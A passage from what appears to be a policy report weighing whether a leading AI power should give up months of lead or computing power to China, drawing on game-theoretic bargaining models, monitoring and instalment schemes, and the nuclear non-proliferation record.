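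A lead also gives the leader time to improve security. The leading American companies are not on track to protect their models against a hostile government, and Parrack thinks they would probably need help to do so. A leader might benefit from giving up two months of research to secure its models, because a rival that stole them could erase much of its remaining lead.

The argument is mainly about computing power. An American company with 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart could match the Chinese company's research with 29% of its own chips, if their models were equally good, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese company, it would need 57% of its chips. By the square-root rule, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese company's, and it would gain about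 five months on that company every year while still pacing.

Parrack adds that the United States would keep its advantage in the number of AI workers even if the two countries' models stayed equally capable. If the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, and China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Parrack thinks even 9 to 1 would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

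That conclusion depends on numbers making up for quality. Nine defenders may not stop one attacker that can find weaknesses none of them can, so the argument is most likely to hold while the two countries' models remain close in capability.

### Three ways the argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, holds that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match American capabilities. It judged that China had enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000, and possibly to keep up as American clusters grew several times larger. By 2030, though, a single frontier model could require millions of chips.

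Pooling would weaken the American advantage in research speed much more than the advantage in AI workers, because it moves chips around without creating any. China could not use the same chips for research and for running AI at the same time. If the United States had nine times China's computing power, any American company with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China.

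Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. If China doubled its computing power while the American total stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 9 to 4.5. If the ratio between the leading companies fell in proportion, from 3.5 to 1.75, American research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as Chinese research. A leader that slows down is relying on its advantage in chips, so it needs to know early if that advantage is shrinking.

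The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident and see China pull ahead, which could easily happen if the size of the lead is uncertain. If the lead is between six and nine months, a leader that gives up six has between zero and three left, and it may not know how many. Whether it could recover depends on how good the rival's AI had become. The estimate that American research would be 1.9 times as fast assumes equally capable models. A rival with better models would get more research out of each chip, and if it got 3.5 times as much, its leading company would match the American one in research speed. Nobody has shown how many months of lead would give the rival that much, but a few months would matter more once AI was doing most of the research.

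### What the rival gets from lost months and lost chips

If Forethought's figures are roughly right, giving up months of lead is a weak concession. Suppose the leader gives up a six-month lead, so that the two countries' best models are equally capable, and then returns to full speed. Its research is 1.87 times as fast as the rival's, so it gains 0.87 months on the rival every month and regains its six-month lead in about seven months. The concession would mostly have postponed the danger to the rival.

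Computing power is harder to regain. The table is based on the square-root rule and the assumption that the ratio between the leading companies changes in proportion to the national ratio.

| What the leader does with its 9 units | National ratio | American research speed relative to China's | Time needed to regain six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 9 to 1 | 1.9 | 7 months |
| Retires 3 units | 6 to 1 | 1.5 | 11 months |
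| Transfers 1 unit to the rival | 4 to 1 | 1.2 | 24 months |
| Transfers 1.8 units to the rival | 2.6 to 1 | 1.0 | Never, at these ratios |

If the leader transferred a fifth of its computing power, it would lose its whole advantage in research speed but could still run 2.6 times as many AI workers as the rival. The rival would see a much larger and more lasting change from this transfer than from a six-month pause.

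The leader's losses are correspondingly larger. It loses AI workers from its economy and defence, and chips for safety research. Retiring 3 units would remove a third of all these, along with a third of the new medicines and other benefits that the chips might have produced. The leader could change the ratio by the same amount by transferring fewer chips to the rival instead, but the rival could use them for weapons.

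The effect of a one-time transfer would also shrink as both countries built more chips. If the United States transferred 1 unit, leaving the totals at 8 and 2, and the two countries then added 9 units and 1 unit, the totals would be 17 and 3, and the ratio would rise from 4 to 5.7. To hold it at 4, the leader would have to accept a lasting limit or keep transferring chips.

Capping the share of chips used for research falls between a pause and a real loss of computing power. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share it uses to make AI more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. This slows research considerably, but the company keeps every chip and has more AI at work than before. It could move the chips back to research as soon as the policy changed. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies use their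 computing power. If the rival could see the audits, it would at least get some warning of such a move.

China may want more than any of these measures would give it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a slowdown that preserved the nine-to-one ratio would offer China little, however many months it lasted. Salib also argues that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

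The value of a lead measured in months also depends on what the rival believes. A Chinese government that thought the first country to automate AI research would win for good might care more about six months than about the ratio of chips. If the American government thought it could easily regain those months, it could offer China something valuable while giving up little. But this exchange would work only as long as China did not also believe that the United States could easily regain them.

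### The case against losing any lead

Thiessen (2026) argues against a slowdown in *The AI danger that matters most?* because a lost lead in AI may be impossible to recover. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. But each generation of AI models helps to build the next, so a country that fell behind would have worse tools than its rival and would fall further behind. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril, who says the United States must be as careful as possible but cannot slow down.

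Brose's company develops AI-driven military systems and would probably profit from a race, but that does not make the argument wrong. The argument matches the earlier example of research becoming four times as fast, with the United States in the rival's place. Parrack assumes that a leader with more chips could make up lost time before such a gap opened, while Brose assumes that better models would outweigh more chips. Both could be right at different times. Losing months might do little harm now but be ruinous once AI can do most AI research, and nobody knows exactly when that will happen.

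A cautious leader could give up some months of its lead early, while it can still regain them, and keep the rest. That would protect it from the loss Thiessen fears. But it would also leave the rival exposed in the period that matters most, so the concession would do little to reassure the rival.

Thiessen's argument applies just as well to China, which then has the motive for a preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman found in the case for racing. If an American government refused to give up any of its lead because of Thiessen's argument, it would need to spend more on hardening and deterrence.

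## How the remaining gap decides whether a sharing bargain lasts

When a leader gives up part of its lead, the rival may become less afraid, but it may also start to think it can win. If the leader keeps a very long lead, it may soon see no point in sharing anything more. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that could fail in either way. The leader shares some of its AI discoveries, and in return the rival stops trying to build the most powerful AI itself. They took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to carry out. Aschenbrenner also used the treaty as a model.

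### The race and the bargain

Two states accumulate AI discoveries, and the leader starts one or more discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research yields a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident or other harmful failure with probability φ, and each failure by either state lowers both states' payoffs by λ.

A discovery is worth α per period. If only one state has it, that state gets the full α, and if both have it, each gets half. One discovery will be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but nobody knows in advance which one. Each new discovery at the frontier has probability θ of being transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains τ in every later period, the other loses κ, and neither has any more moves.

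At the end of each period, the leading state can share as many of its extra discoveries as it likes. These carry no risk of failure for the other state, because the leader has already tried them.

Under the bargain, the rival does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery short of transformative AI, which ends the game, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the rival does any research, both return to racing permanently. Game theorists call this punishment a *grim trigger*. While the bargain lasts, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the rival gets new technology without doing research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

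### Why knowledge can work where cash cannot

The leader could instead pay the rival to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the rival can take the money and go on racing. Regular payments can fail too, because the leader keeps making discoveries while the rival makes none. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to avoid one. If the rival would drop out anyway once it was far enough behind, the leader can eventually stop paying. The rival foresees this and starts racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the start, so no deal is possible.

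Sharing discoveries avoids this problem by keeping the rival the same distance behind. The rival can resume racing at any time with the same chance of winning, so the leader has as much reason to share in the twentieth period as in the first.

Stafford and Trager find some cases where only cash works and others where either cash or knowledge does. Knowledge has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the rival use the leader's AI without learning how it works. They don't model this, but it would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the leader could cut off access once the rival had fallen too far behind to race. The same goes for supplying medicines or cheap energy.

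### Too much lead and too little

Stafford and Trager describe a *Hopeless Laggard effect*, in which a long enough lead prevents a race because a rival with almost no chance of winning settles for what it can get. They prove that the effect holds only if the benefit from each discovery, α, is low enough. In that case, the rival either drops out by itself or accepts a bargain, which the leader keeps to avoid the failures that the rival's research would cause. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) cites an earlier model in which competitors that learn they are far behind may similarly give up the prize.

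If α is higher, the rival keeps researching however far behind it is, and a leader that is far enough ahead prefers not to share its discoveries. The two can then avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the *Goldilocks effect*. This middle range exists if discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be transformative, and the stakes of coming first are high. If α is too high, no gap prevents a race. AI discoveries already earn large sums, so it seems unsafe for a leader to count on the Hopeless Laggard effect.

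In the main example, ν is 0.4 and θ is 0.1, so a leader researching alone needs 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and each state's research causes failures that lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each period counts for 5% less than the one before. With these numbers, the rival breaks the bargain at a gap of 1, both keep it at 2, and the leader breaks it at 3 or more. The solution also gives the amount each state gains or loses by keeping the bargain. The leader's figures apply when it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share.

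| Gap in discoveries | Rival's chance of winning a race | Rival's gain from keeping the bargain | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | Rival races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Bargain lasts |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.3 | Leader stops sharing |

The leader gains 9 by withholding one discovery, whatever the gap. But withholding breaks the bargain, which exposes the leader to more failures and to the risk that the rival will overtake it. Those losses come to about 9.8 at a gap of 2 but only 8.5 at a gap of 3, where the rival is less of a threat.

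Stafford and Trager hold the gap constant, but a leader could first give up some of its lead to bring the gap into the range where a bargain lasts. In their example, a leader that is 3 ahead gains 0.8 by handing over one discovery and starting the bargain at 2. If it hands over two, the rival will be only 1 behind and will race. A leader that is 4 ahead could hand over two and get a lasting bargain, but it would be 9.5 worse off than if it had raced. It would make that sacrifice only if doing so also removed some other danger, such as a one-in-ten chance of a war that would leave it 100 worse off.

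Nobody can count real discoveries this way, and the model doesn't specify whether a period is a week or a year, so a real agreement would need a cruder measure. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. If the leader always shared everything more than a year old, the gap would stay at about a year.

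The leader may also be unwilling to share AI at all, because it is a general-purpose technology. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models transfers between countries whose income is not secure from each other and finds that a leader might refuse to transfer such a technology.

### A rival that fears losing more

Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to keep. If the loser of a race lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the rival would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would always break it because it would have too little to fear from a race.

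If the loss for whichever state comes second rises to 10, a bargain lasts at gaps of 3 and 4 instead of 2. The rival now gives up its chance of winning only when that chance is smaller, and the leader will give up more to be sure of winning. But the two states may not fear defeat equally. If the rival would lose 10 and the leader only 4, the rival accepts only gaps of 3 or more and the leader keeps sharing only at gaps up to 2, so no bargain lasts.

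The opposite happens when the rival can attack. In the model of preventive war, a rival that dreads domination will tolerate only a small shift in power, so the leader has to give up more of its lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, the same rival can only race or hold back, and it will hold back only if it is further behind. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future work. If the rival could either race or attack, a very frightened one might race if the gap were small and attack if it were large, and there might be no safe gap in between. The leader would then have to make an attack more difficult, for example by hardening its data centres, before a longer lead became safe.

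### After the leader wins

The bargain does not make the promise to share after winning more credible. The game ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the rival then suffers the full loss even though it cooperated. In effect, the leader compensates the rival in advance for losing. In the main example, the discoveries the rival receives under the bargain are worth about 35 to it, and it loses about as much by coming second. It accepts because racing from 2 behind would leave it worse off.

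*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes an even worse outcome for the loser of the race to AGI. In its model, the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate as a nuclear power facing a first strike could. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, coming second would be much less damaging. The rival would be safer, but the leader would also have less reason to share.

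A promise to share could still help if the rival believed it even slightly. In the case where the rival would lose 10 per period and the leader would lose 4, no gap made both sides willing to keep the bargain. But if the rival thought that keeping the bargain would reduce its loss to 9, it would accept a gap of 2, at which the leader is also willing to continue. A rival racing from 2 behind would probably be defeated anyway, so slightly better treatment of a cooperative loser by the winner is enough to change the rival's choice.

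The bargain is also likely to weaken as transformative AI gets closer. If each discovery had a 30% chance of being transformative instead of 10%, and the other numbers in the main example stayed the same, the rival would cooperate only at a gap of 5 or more and the leader only at 3 or less, so no gap would keep both cooperating. Stafford and Trager keep this chance constant. If both states expected it to rise, they would expect the bargain to break down, which could make them less willing to keep it in the meantime.

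### Secret research and growing computing power

The bargain can survive some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the rival can do research without the leader seeing it, though a failure would reveal it. For some parameter values, the rival still does better by not cheating, particularly if failures are very damaging or transformative AI is far away. In another extension, the rival cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. The bargain can then collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing left to share, because the rival cannot tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager do not analyze the case where neither side can see what the other is doing.

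*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that each see the other's progress only when the other deploys an AI system. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think this result might also apply to the United States and China.

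An agreement can also become harder to enforce even if the gap stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The rival starts six months behind, but if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would learn less from the leader's work as the gap closed. After two years of pause, the extra chips would let it catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so it would need more monitoring. In Gan's example, both countries find the necessary monitoring worth its cost only until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32.

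Transferring computing power gives the rival a more lasting concession than a pause does, but it also makes the rival harder to deter. In Gan's model, a rival that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leader should therefore arrange the extra monitoring before it hands over the chips.

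Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. With Gan's numbers, a rival that cheated from the start would overtake the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone matters, the leader has much less to fear from cheating.

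### Models without a gap, or without a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can sometimes give up its whole lead without restarting the race. Each of the two companies earns more as its own AI improves and less as the other's does. If the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is high enough, the leader may pause until the other company catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. A tie is dangerous in Stafford and Trager's model because either state might take the prize, but Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize.

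But the other company also has to slow down once it has caught up. In one example, a leader that slows down for a company that never stops racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so sacrificing the lead does not by itself determine which one follows.

RAND's two models of the race concern the United States and China. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

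A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the loss is larger, each holds back as long as it expects the other to. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the gain is 16, so a loss of 10 would not stop the race. If the winner shared enough to raise B to 60, the gain would fall to 8 and mutual restraint would become stable. A promise to share could therefore prevent a race, but only if both countries believed it beforehand.

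In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries then collect interim returns. Each gets C if both hold back and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. With a grim trigger, restraint lasts if

p/(1 − p) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, and the right side is what it gains by moving first. Suppose C is 3, D is 2, F is 4 and c is 10, and B is 20 again. If AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in each round, the loss is 34 and the gain is about 2.6, so restraint lasts easily. If the chance is 80%, the loss is about 10 and the gain is about 13, so both countries accelerate. As in Stafford and Trager's model, cooperation is easiest to sustain while the decisive breakthrough is still far off.

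The two models differ on how a larger prize affects cooperation. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it makes restraint harder, because a country that holds back has only an even chance of winning the prize. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader is sure to win, so a larger prize gives it more reason to keep sharing. Abraham and colleagues' model probably describes near-equals better, but its countries are identical, so it cannot show how much of a lead to give up.

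Root is more pessimistic. In the simplest version of Root's model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each sabotages the other instead. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse, and cooperation becomes possible only when the shared risks accumulate. For Abraham and colleagues, repeated play can help, but only because neither country knows which round will be the last and both expect to be able to punish a cheat. A successful first strike would remove the ability to punish, so a leader that protected its data centres against attack might make a sharing bargain more likely to last.

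## Exploitation by the rival and the transfer of dangerous capability

If a leader gives up part of its lead, the rival may take the concession and keep racing, or turn shared technology into weapons. It may also demand more once it sees that the leader can constrain itself. The steps that reassure the rival may also make the leader easier to attack. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the rival holds back because racing would leave it worse off, but few real concessions would give a rival such a clear incentive to hold back.

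### A rival that takes the concession and keeps racing

How much harm this does depends on what the leader wanted to achieve by giving up part of its lead. If it only wanted to prevent an attack, the rival does not have to do anything in return. In the worked example from Fearon's model, the leader cancels 0.225 of the planned fall in the rival's chance of winning a war, and the rival keeps the peace because it no longer gains from fighting. If the rival also races, the leader can give up less. For example, if the rival's own research restores 0.1 of that chance, the leader has to cancel only 0.125. A leader that ignored this research and cancelled the full 0.225 would keep a smaller lead than it safely could.

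Exploitation does more damage when the leader makes concessions in exchange for the rival's restraint, such as slower research or an end to sabotage. The rival gives something up by restraining itself, and it can secretly stop doing so. If the leader has already made the whole concession, it has nothing left to withhold.

One remedy is to transfer the chips in instalments. Suppose the leader agrees to send ten equal batches of chips, one every three months, while the rival keeps its research below an agreed limit. The leader stops at the first breach it detects. If the rival breaks the limit as soon as the first batch arrives and the leader notices immediately, the leader loses one batch. If the leader takes two more rounds to notice, it loses three.

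| Batches | Time between batches | Time needed to detect a breach | Share of the transfer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 months | None | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 10 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 20 | 1.5 months | 6 months | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 10 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Sending chips in smaller batches only partly limits the leader's losses, because it keeps sending them until it notices a breach. Even if it sent the chips at a steady rate over 30 months, it would lose a fifth of them in the six months before it noticed. To lose less, it would have to detect breaches sooner or spread the transfer over more years. But chips that arrive in the fourth year would do little to reassure a rival that expects AI to settle the balance of power within three years.

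Instalments also give little protection against a breach near the end. If detection takes two further rounds, the rival can break the limit in the eighth round and still collect all ten batches, although the leader would have had seven rounds of restraint by then. The leader can avoid this problem by setting no final instalment, so that a breach always puts future batches at risk.

Another drawback of very small instalments is that the leader learns little about the rival in the first rounds, though it also risks little. This follows from Kydd's theory of reassurance, because a hostile state gains by behaving well while the stakes are tiny and waiting for larger ones.

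### How long a breach can stay hidden

Detection may take longer than six months. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how slowly the United States came to understand North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea began building a reactor in secret in about 1980. American intelligence spotted the construction in 1982, realised in 1984 that the reactor was larger and better suited to making plutonium than it had thought, and became convinced only in 1989 that North Korea was seeking weapons. By the time the United States organised international action in 1992, North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

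AI is harder to recognise than a reactor, which is at least a distinctive building. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and it is used throughout both sectors. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. That might help a leading state check that the rival's army was not using its chips, but it would not reveal a secret civilian project to build a better model, which could break the research limit just as badly.

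The leader can reduce its exposure by asking the rival to act first in each round. The rival might open a data centre to inspectors and receive the next batch of chips only after the inspection. The leader then loses nothing if the rival refuses. But the rival bears the risk that the leader will take the concession and then stop sharing, and a weaker state that already fears domination may be unable to accept that risk. The leader is stronger, so it can more easily bear the risk of taking a small first step.

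Governments may also hesitate to admit that a deal has failed, so the leader could arrange for chip deliveries to stop automatically. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a member reported serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule would spare the leader a new political decision, though a false alarm could end a deal that was working.

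### What civilian nuclear aid did for weapons programmes

Nuclear policy has long faced the danger that a rival will turn shared technology into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them, and the treaty guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner takes this bargain as a model for AI, as do Stafford and Trager. The bargain is a poor model if the peaceful technology helped countries build bombs.

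*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially when they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

A recipient can keep using the aid after it stops being an ally. The United States helped Iran's civilian nuclear programme from 1957 to 1979, while the two countries were allies, and supplied a research reactor in Tehran. According to Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran secretly experimented between 1988 and 1992 with extracting plutonium from material it had irradiated in that reactor. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied.

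In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower and more dangerous kind of help: assistance with weapon design, bomb-grade material, and help building plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He excluded ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges. Twelve countries had received such help by 2000, and Kroenig estimates that it raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about eightfold, an increase of 711%. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

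These estimates are imprecise. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times the risk. Countries that want a bomb also look harder for help, which could make the help seem more effective than it was. Kroenig partly addresses this problem by comparing recipients with similar countries that received no help, and finds an even larger effect, of more than 1,200%. Matching countries on wealth, industry and alliances cannot fully account for how badly a government wants a weapon, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. French engineers built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant, and Israel went from a small research programme to a bomb in under a decade.

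Recipients can also become suppliers. The Soviet Union helped China with enrichment and plutonium plants between 1958 and 1960. China gave Pakistan bomb-grade uranium and a weapon design in the 1980s, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. A leader that teaches its rival how to build advanced AI should expect the knowledge to spread to others. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries less about states than about individuals and small groups who might use AI to design deadly pathogens. The leader and the rival both have reason to keep such abilities from these people, so the leader need not include those abilities in a bargain.

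### The defence of the nuclear bargain

Miller disputes that nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. If countries still building their first reactors are also counted as having an energy programme, the chance is 0.51% with a programme and 0.20% without. Most of that difference disappears once Miller accounts for wealth and industry. Countries with energy programmes then have an estimated 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Among countries that sought the bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes got it, as did three of the eight without.

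The cases are again few. The 0.17% represents one country and the 0.51% only four, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. But Miller also lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, which would be surprising if having reactors tempted countries to seek weapons as strongly as many analysts feared.

Miller's finding is compatible with Kroenig's, because a power station is a much less direct route to a bomb than an enrichment plant. It conflicts more with Fuhrmann's, partly because the two counted different things. Miller counts only countries that were operating or building power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Such a country may still have gained trained scientists and a research reactor.

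Miller attributes the weak link to what suppliers did. An energy programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it leaves a country with more to lose from sanctions. Thirty-one countries were running nuclear power programmes when Miller wrote, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The others needed regular deliveries, which suppliers could stop. In the 1970s, the United States also blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and plutonium technology to five countries, including South Korea and Taiwan. The bargain worked best where suppliers controlled something the recipient needed continually and withheld the most dangerous technology.

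Fuhrmann would make this a general condition of aid by requiring recipients to forgo their own enrichment and plutonium plants. The United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and the Obama administration later negotiated the same terms with Taiwan. American officials call this the "Gold Standard", but Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, notes that the State Department seemed to want to disown it almost as soon as news of the Taiwan deal came out. Suppliers have struggled to insist on strict conditions everywhere, even when they know which technology is dangerous.

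It is much harder to say which technology to withhold in AI than in the nuclear case. Fearon suggests that the most important military effect of advanced AI may be to make a country's defence industry far more efficient. A model that improves factories in general would do that without designing a weapon. However, the nuclear record may exaggerate the danger of giving a rival something it could not have made itself. Most recipients of nuclear aid were far behind their suppliers and could not have built the plants quickly alone. China already has capable AI companies, so a transfer would more often save it time than give it a capability it could never have developed.

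### What chips and copied models have done for China

Chinese developers have already gained a great deal from American AI without any sharing agreement. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been twice that, a year to 18 months, if Chinese companies had not copied American models through distillation (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, July 2026).

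Anthropic sells the models in question and was calling for tighter controls, so it had reasons to stress the damage. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese companies would have progressed without copying, and they might have put more effort into their own methods. Even so, if copying accounts for only half of what Chhabra claims, it has shortened the US lead by three to four and a half months.

The copying also shows how hard it is to withdraw access. Chinese companies needed only the answers that the models gave to paying customers, not the models themselves. Chhabra said that each week Anthropic was closing millions of accounts that helped with distillation. A leader that offered its rival monitored use of a model would know who the customer was and could limit the number and type of questions. But the rival could still use anything it had learned before the leader cut it off.

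Chips are easier to control, but Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

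Halving the company's research speed would mean losing about three-quarters of its chips, under the rule of thumb that speed grows with the square root of computing power. That seems a large share, and release dates also depend on other things. Smuggled and Chinese-made chips could also make up for some of the loss. But if Moonshot's expectation is even roughly right, rented chips have helped the rival a lot, and the leader can still cut off access to them. That makes them a better concession than a model if the leader's main worry is exploitation.

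### What the leader can and cannot take back

Instalments protect the leader best when it can also recover what it has already given. For some of the most valuable transfers, it can't.

| What the leader shares | What it can stop later | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Further use | What it learned or copied from the answers |
| Use of chips in foreign data centres | Further use | The models it trained on them |
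| Chips delivered to the rival | Repairs and replacements | The chips, for as long as they work |
| Model weights | Later versions | A complete working copy |
| Training methods and other know-how | Further teaching | Everything its researchers have learned |
| Medicines and security repairs | Further supplies | Those it already has |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so a leader could not rely on safeguards inside a model it had given away.

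Model weights are also hard to share in instalments. A leader can send chips in ten batches, but a tenth of a model's weights is useless. The rival would get the whole model in one delivery and could break the agreement the next day. Know-how is similarly hard to divide when a single idea makes most of the difference. The leader could share in smaller steps by sending older models first and newer ones later, but it could not take back any model it had sent.

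A rival can rely less on a transfer the more easily the leader can reverse it. This weakens the apparent case for reversible transfers, because a rival that fears what the leader will do after winning has little use for access that the leader can end on the day it wins. The November rule reminds any Chinese official who reads an American offer of computing power of this risk.

A leader could avoid part of this problem by making each transfer reversible for a limited time. It might deliver every batch of chips with a lock that needs regular renewal, and remove the lock permanently once it had checked the rival's conduct. If the leader took two further rounds to detect a breach, the latest three batches would still have their locks, and it could disable them all. The rival would keep only the chips it had earned by complying. Reliable controls of this sort do not yet exist, and Patell and Guest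 cite an estimate that flexible controls built into AI hardware could take several years to develop. The rival would also have to trust the leader to remove the locks on time.

A leading state can also limit the damage by sharing things that help defence more than attack. An AI system that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and Fearon considers the net effect unclear when both sides have such systems. The leader could keep the system and share the repairs. A repair still shows attackers where to look on machines that haven't been updated, but it is much less dangerous than the tool that found the flaw. Sharing vaccines and protection for power grids would also make the rival safer without adding much to its forces.

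Defensive technologies serve the leader's purpose directly if the rival fears cyberattack or biological weapons, because they reduce the harm the leader could later do to the rival. But the effect depends on what the rival is defending. A missile shield might encourage the rival to attack by reducing its fear of retaliation. The leader should prefer to share technologies that protect the rival's people and its ability to retaliate over those that would let it start a war safely.

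### Demands for further concessions

A state that cannot make binding promises has an excuse for refusing to make them. If the leader found a way to bind itself, it would lose that excuse, and its adversaries might threaten it until it accepted commitments unrelated to their own safety. Patell and Guest leave this question to future research. They think respect for other countries' sovereignty might be a reasonable demand, but other demands might not be.

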